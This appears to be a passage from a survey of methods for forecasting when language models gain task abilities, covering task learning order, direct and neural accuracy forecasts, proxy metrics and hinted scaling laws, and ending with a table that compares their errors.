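The order in which a model learns tasks might be predictable even if nobody can say when it will learn each one. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks. The tasks included copying a word, making a plural, translating, and combinations such as translating a word and then reversing it. They took about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each model's training and noted when the model first passed 80% accuracy on each task.

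Then they compared the order of the tasks across all 45 pairs of models. The average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The lowest was 0.64, between the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 and the 410-million-parameter Pythia, and the highest was 0.93. Copying came early in every model, and translation came later than changes of letter case.

Even with a correlation of 0.81, a task's positions in two models' lists of 91 would typically differ by about 16 places if no tasks tied. Some tasks did tie, because Liu, Sun and colleagues put every task that a model never learned into one group at the end. Part of the agreement may come from these tasks being too hard for most of the models. The agreement dropped sharply when they used a fraction of each model's best score as the threshold instead of a fixed accuracy. They suggest that a weak model can reach most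 of its own best score early without being able to do the task.

Tasks built from two simpler ones usually came after both (54 of 76 cases). The combined task came before one of its parts in 19 cases and before both in three, so knowing a task's parts doesn't give a strict rule for when it will come.

The study also predicted the whole learning curve of a combined task without using that task's scores. It did this by comparing the model's internal activity on that task with its activity on other tasks, then blending the learning curves of the most similar ones. The predictions correlated well with the real curves (average R² of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model). The method doesn't forecast later performance, because it uses the other tasks' scores from the same point in training. It also measures internal activity only on questions the model answered correctly, so it can't be applied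 to a task that no model has got right.

### Forecasts that start from a visible trend

The direct method of Krajewski and colleagues predicts accuracy from compute without using the loss. They fitted it to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times more. All the runs in this test had 20 training tokens per parameter, so 6.7 times more compute means only about 2.6 times more parameters. The average error was 2.0 points, with a range from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K. They left runs with accuracy close to chance out of the fit, so every forecast started from a rise that was already visible.

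In a separate comparison, the direct formula's average error was 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors compounding across the two steps. Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite, with an average error of over 30 points when they predicted accuracy from size and data in a single step. The two teams used different formulas, and the gap between fitted and target models was far larger in Bhagia and colleagues' test, so neither result shows that one approach is better in general.

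Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to forecast accuracy instead of using a fixed formula. They trained it on 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. The network predicts accuracy over the rest of a new run from the accuracies in the first 20% of training and the model's probabilities for 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Its average error on the 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the logistic curves were given the true later loss.

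Most of the network's advantage seems to come from the run's own early scores, which the logistic curves did not use. On MMLU, the network's predictions were off by 2.0 points, and those of a version without any loss information were off by 2.1. The logistic curve was off by 3.6 points even though it was given the exact loss. That is barely better than the 3.9-point error from always predicting the training runs' average MMLU score.

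An average error over 66 tasks is also a poor test of whether a forecast catches jumps. If three tasks jumped by 40 points and the forecast missed all three, the average error would grow by only 1.8 points. Some tasks may well have been at chance for the first 20% of a run and risen later, but the average doesn't show how well the network predicted those rises. The network was also trained on other runs in which the same tasks rose, except in a test where Hu, Pan and colleagues withheld 13 tasks from its training.

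Loss on ordinary text may be the wrong signal for a hard task. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave a model an expert's written solution and measured how well it predicted each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the right next step when given the earlier ones. They computed ten statistics, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions, and averaged each in eight ways, some giving more weight to rare or uncertain tokens. Each of the resulting 80 scores is a proxy metric, a stand-in for accuracy that can be computed from a single pass through the solution.

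These scores followed smooth power laws during training. When Patel and colleagues used them to extrapolate accuracy over an 18-fold range of compute, the error was about half that of the alternatives. This is promising because the scores can be measured even when a model gets no answers right. But converting a proxy score into a forecast of accuracy requires a fitted curve, and fitting it requires some models that do get answers right. The lower average error also doesn't show that the method can predict a rise that begins after the last fitted checkpoint.

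### Rises with nothing to extrapolate

When every small model scores near zero on a test, a forecaster can make the test easier until the scores rise. The PassUntil method does something similar by drawing thousands of answers to catch rare successes. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) instead gave models hints. They showed the model the beginning of a worked solution, showed it the whole solution with some words masked, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. The hint level H is zero on the original test and grows with the amount of help.

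On GSM8K, accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored near zero without help. More help had much the same effect as more compute. That suggests a single formula for both:

$$A(C,H) = \max\left(F,\; A_0 + \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}\right)$$

C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, F is the floor, and A₀ and A₁ are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid. Suppose β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6. A hint level H of 0.5 adds 3 to the exponent, as much as a 32-fold increase in compute. A small model with that hint should therefore score the same as a model with 32 times the compute and no hint. The hinted scores of small models thus trace part of the curve at compute levels that nobody has reached yet. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

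The test case was Delphi, an open family of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Without hints, models trained with up to about 10²² operations scored near zero on GSM8K, and the largest model scored 25.9%. A hinted law fitted to models with at most 10²⁰ operations predicted that score to within three points, across a 1,000-fold gap in compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. When fitted to just the three smallest models, the ordinary curve's prediction was too high, as one would expect if scores near zero barely constrain the curve.

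This is the clearest case of forecasting a rise that lay wholly beyond the unhinted data. Across several model families and three hard tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. But the formula assumes that help and compute trade off at the same rate all the way down to no help, where the small models provide no evidence. Van Adrichem and colleagues also chose the formula because it fit data from the whole range of models, including the largest, so the forecast wasn't completely blind. The three-point result also used a stronger model that had the solution in its prompt. For a task that no model can do yet, people would have to write the solutions.

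In 2024, Snell and colleagues proposed another way to predict emergent abilities from small models, which is to fine-tune them, or train them further on a particular task. If fine-tuning makes the rise appear at a smaller size, a team can measure it there, but must still estimate how far fine-tuning moved it. The team also has to check that the small models learned the skill and not just the answer format.

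Wu and Lo forecast accuracy on multiple-choice tests from the opposite trends they had found on easy and hard questions. They sorted each test's questions into three groups by difficulty and set the middle group aside. They fitted a fifth-degree polynomial to the graded score on the easy group and a second-degree polynomial to the score on the hard group, averaged the two curves, and converted the result to accuracy with a straight line. All the fits used only models below the point where accuracy takes off. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, while an ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models did not.

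The data stopped just short of the rise. Wu and Lo found the take-off point by looking at the complete accuracy curve, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, and they chose the degrees of the polynomials to match shapes they had already seen. A fifth-degree polynomial is also risky to extrapolate, because it eventually heads towards plus or minus infinity and can turn sharply just outside the data. They presented the forecasts mainly as plots, so the accuracy of their method is hard to compare with that of others.

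| Method | Used for the fit | Held out | Error | Rise wholly beyond the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, Bhagia and colleagues | 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 7 and 13 billion parameters, about 80 and 200 times the compute | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average | No |
| Direct fit, Krajewski and colleagues | Runs at least 5 points above chance | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points on average | No |
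| Neural forecaster, Hu, Pan and colleagues | Other runs, and the first 20% of the new run | The other 80% of the run | 1.99 points on average (logistic: 3.56) | Not tested separately in this average |
| Proxy metrics, Patel and colleagues | Early checkpoints | Up to 18 times the compute | About half that of alternatives | Unclear |
| Hints, van Adrichem and colleagues | Up to 10²⁰ operations | 10²³ operations | Within 3 points (ordinary curve: 13) | Yes, on GSM8K |
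| Easy and hard questions, Wu and Lo | Models below the take-off point | Models above it | Shown as plots | Yes, with the take-off point known |

The errors in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because the forecasts extrapolate over different distances and the scores changed by different amounts. An error of two points is unimpressive when accuracy hardly changes, as in the MMLU results of Hu, Pan and colleagues. On GSM8K, a forecast of no progress would have been 26 points too low for the largest Delphi model, so an error of three points there is much more impressive.
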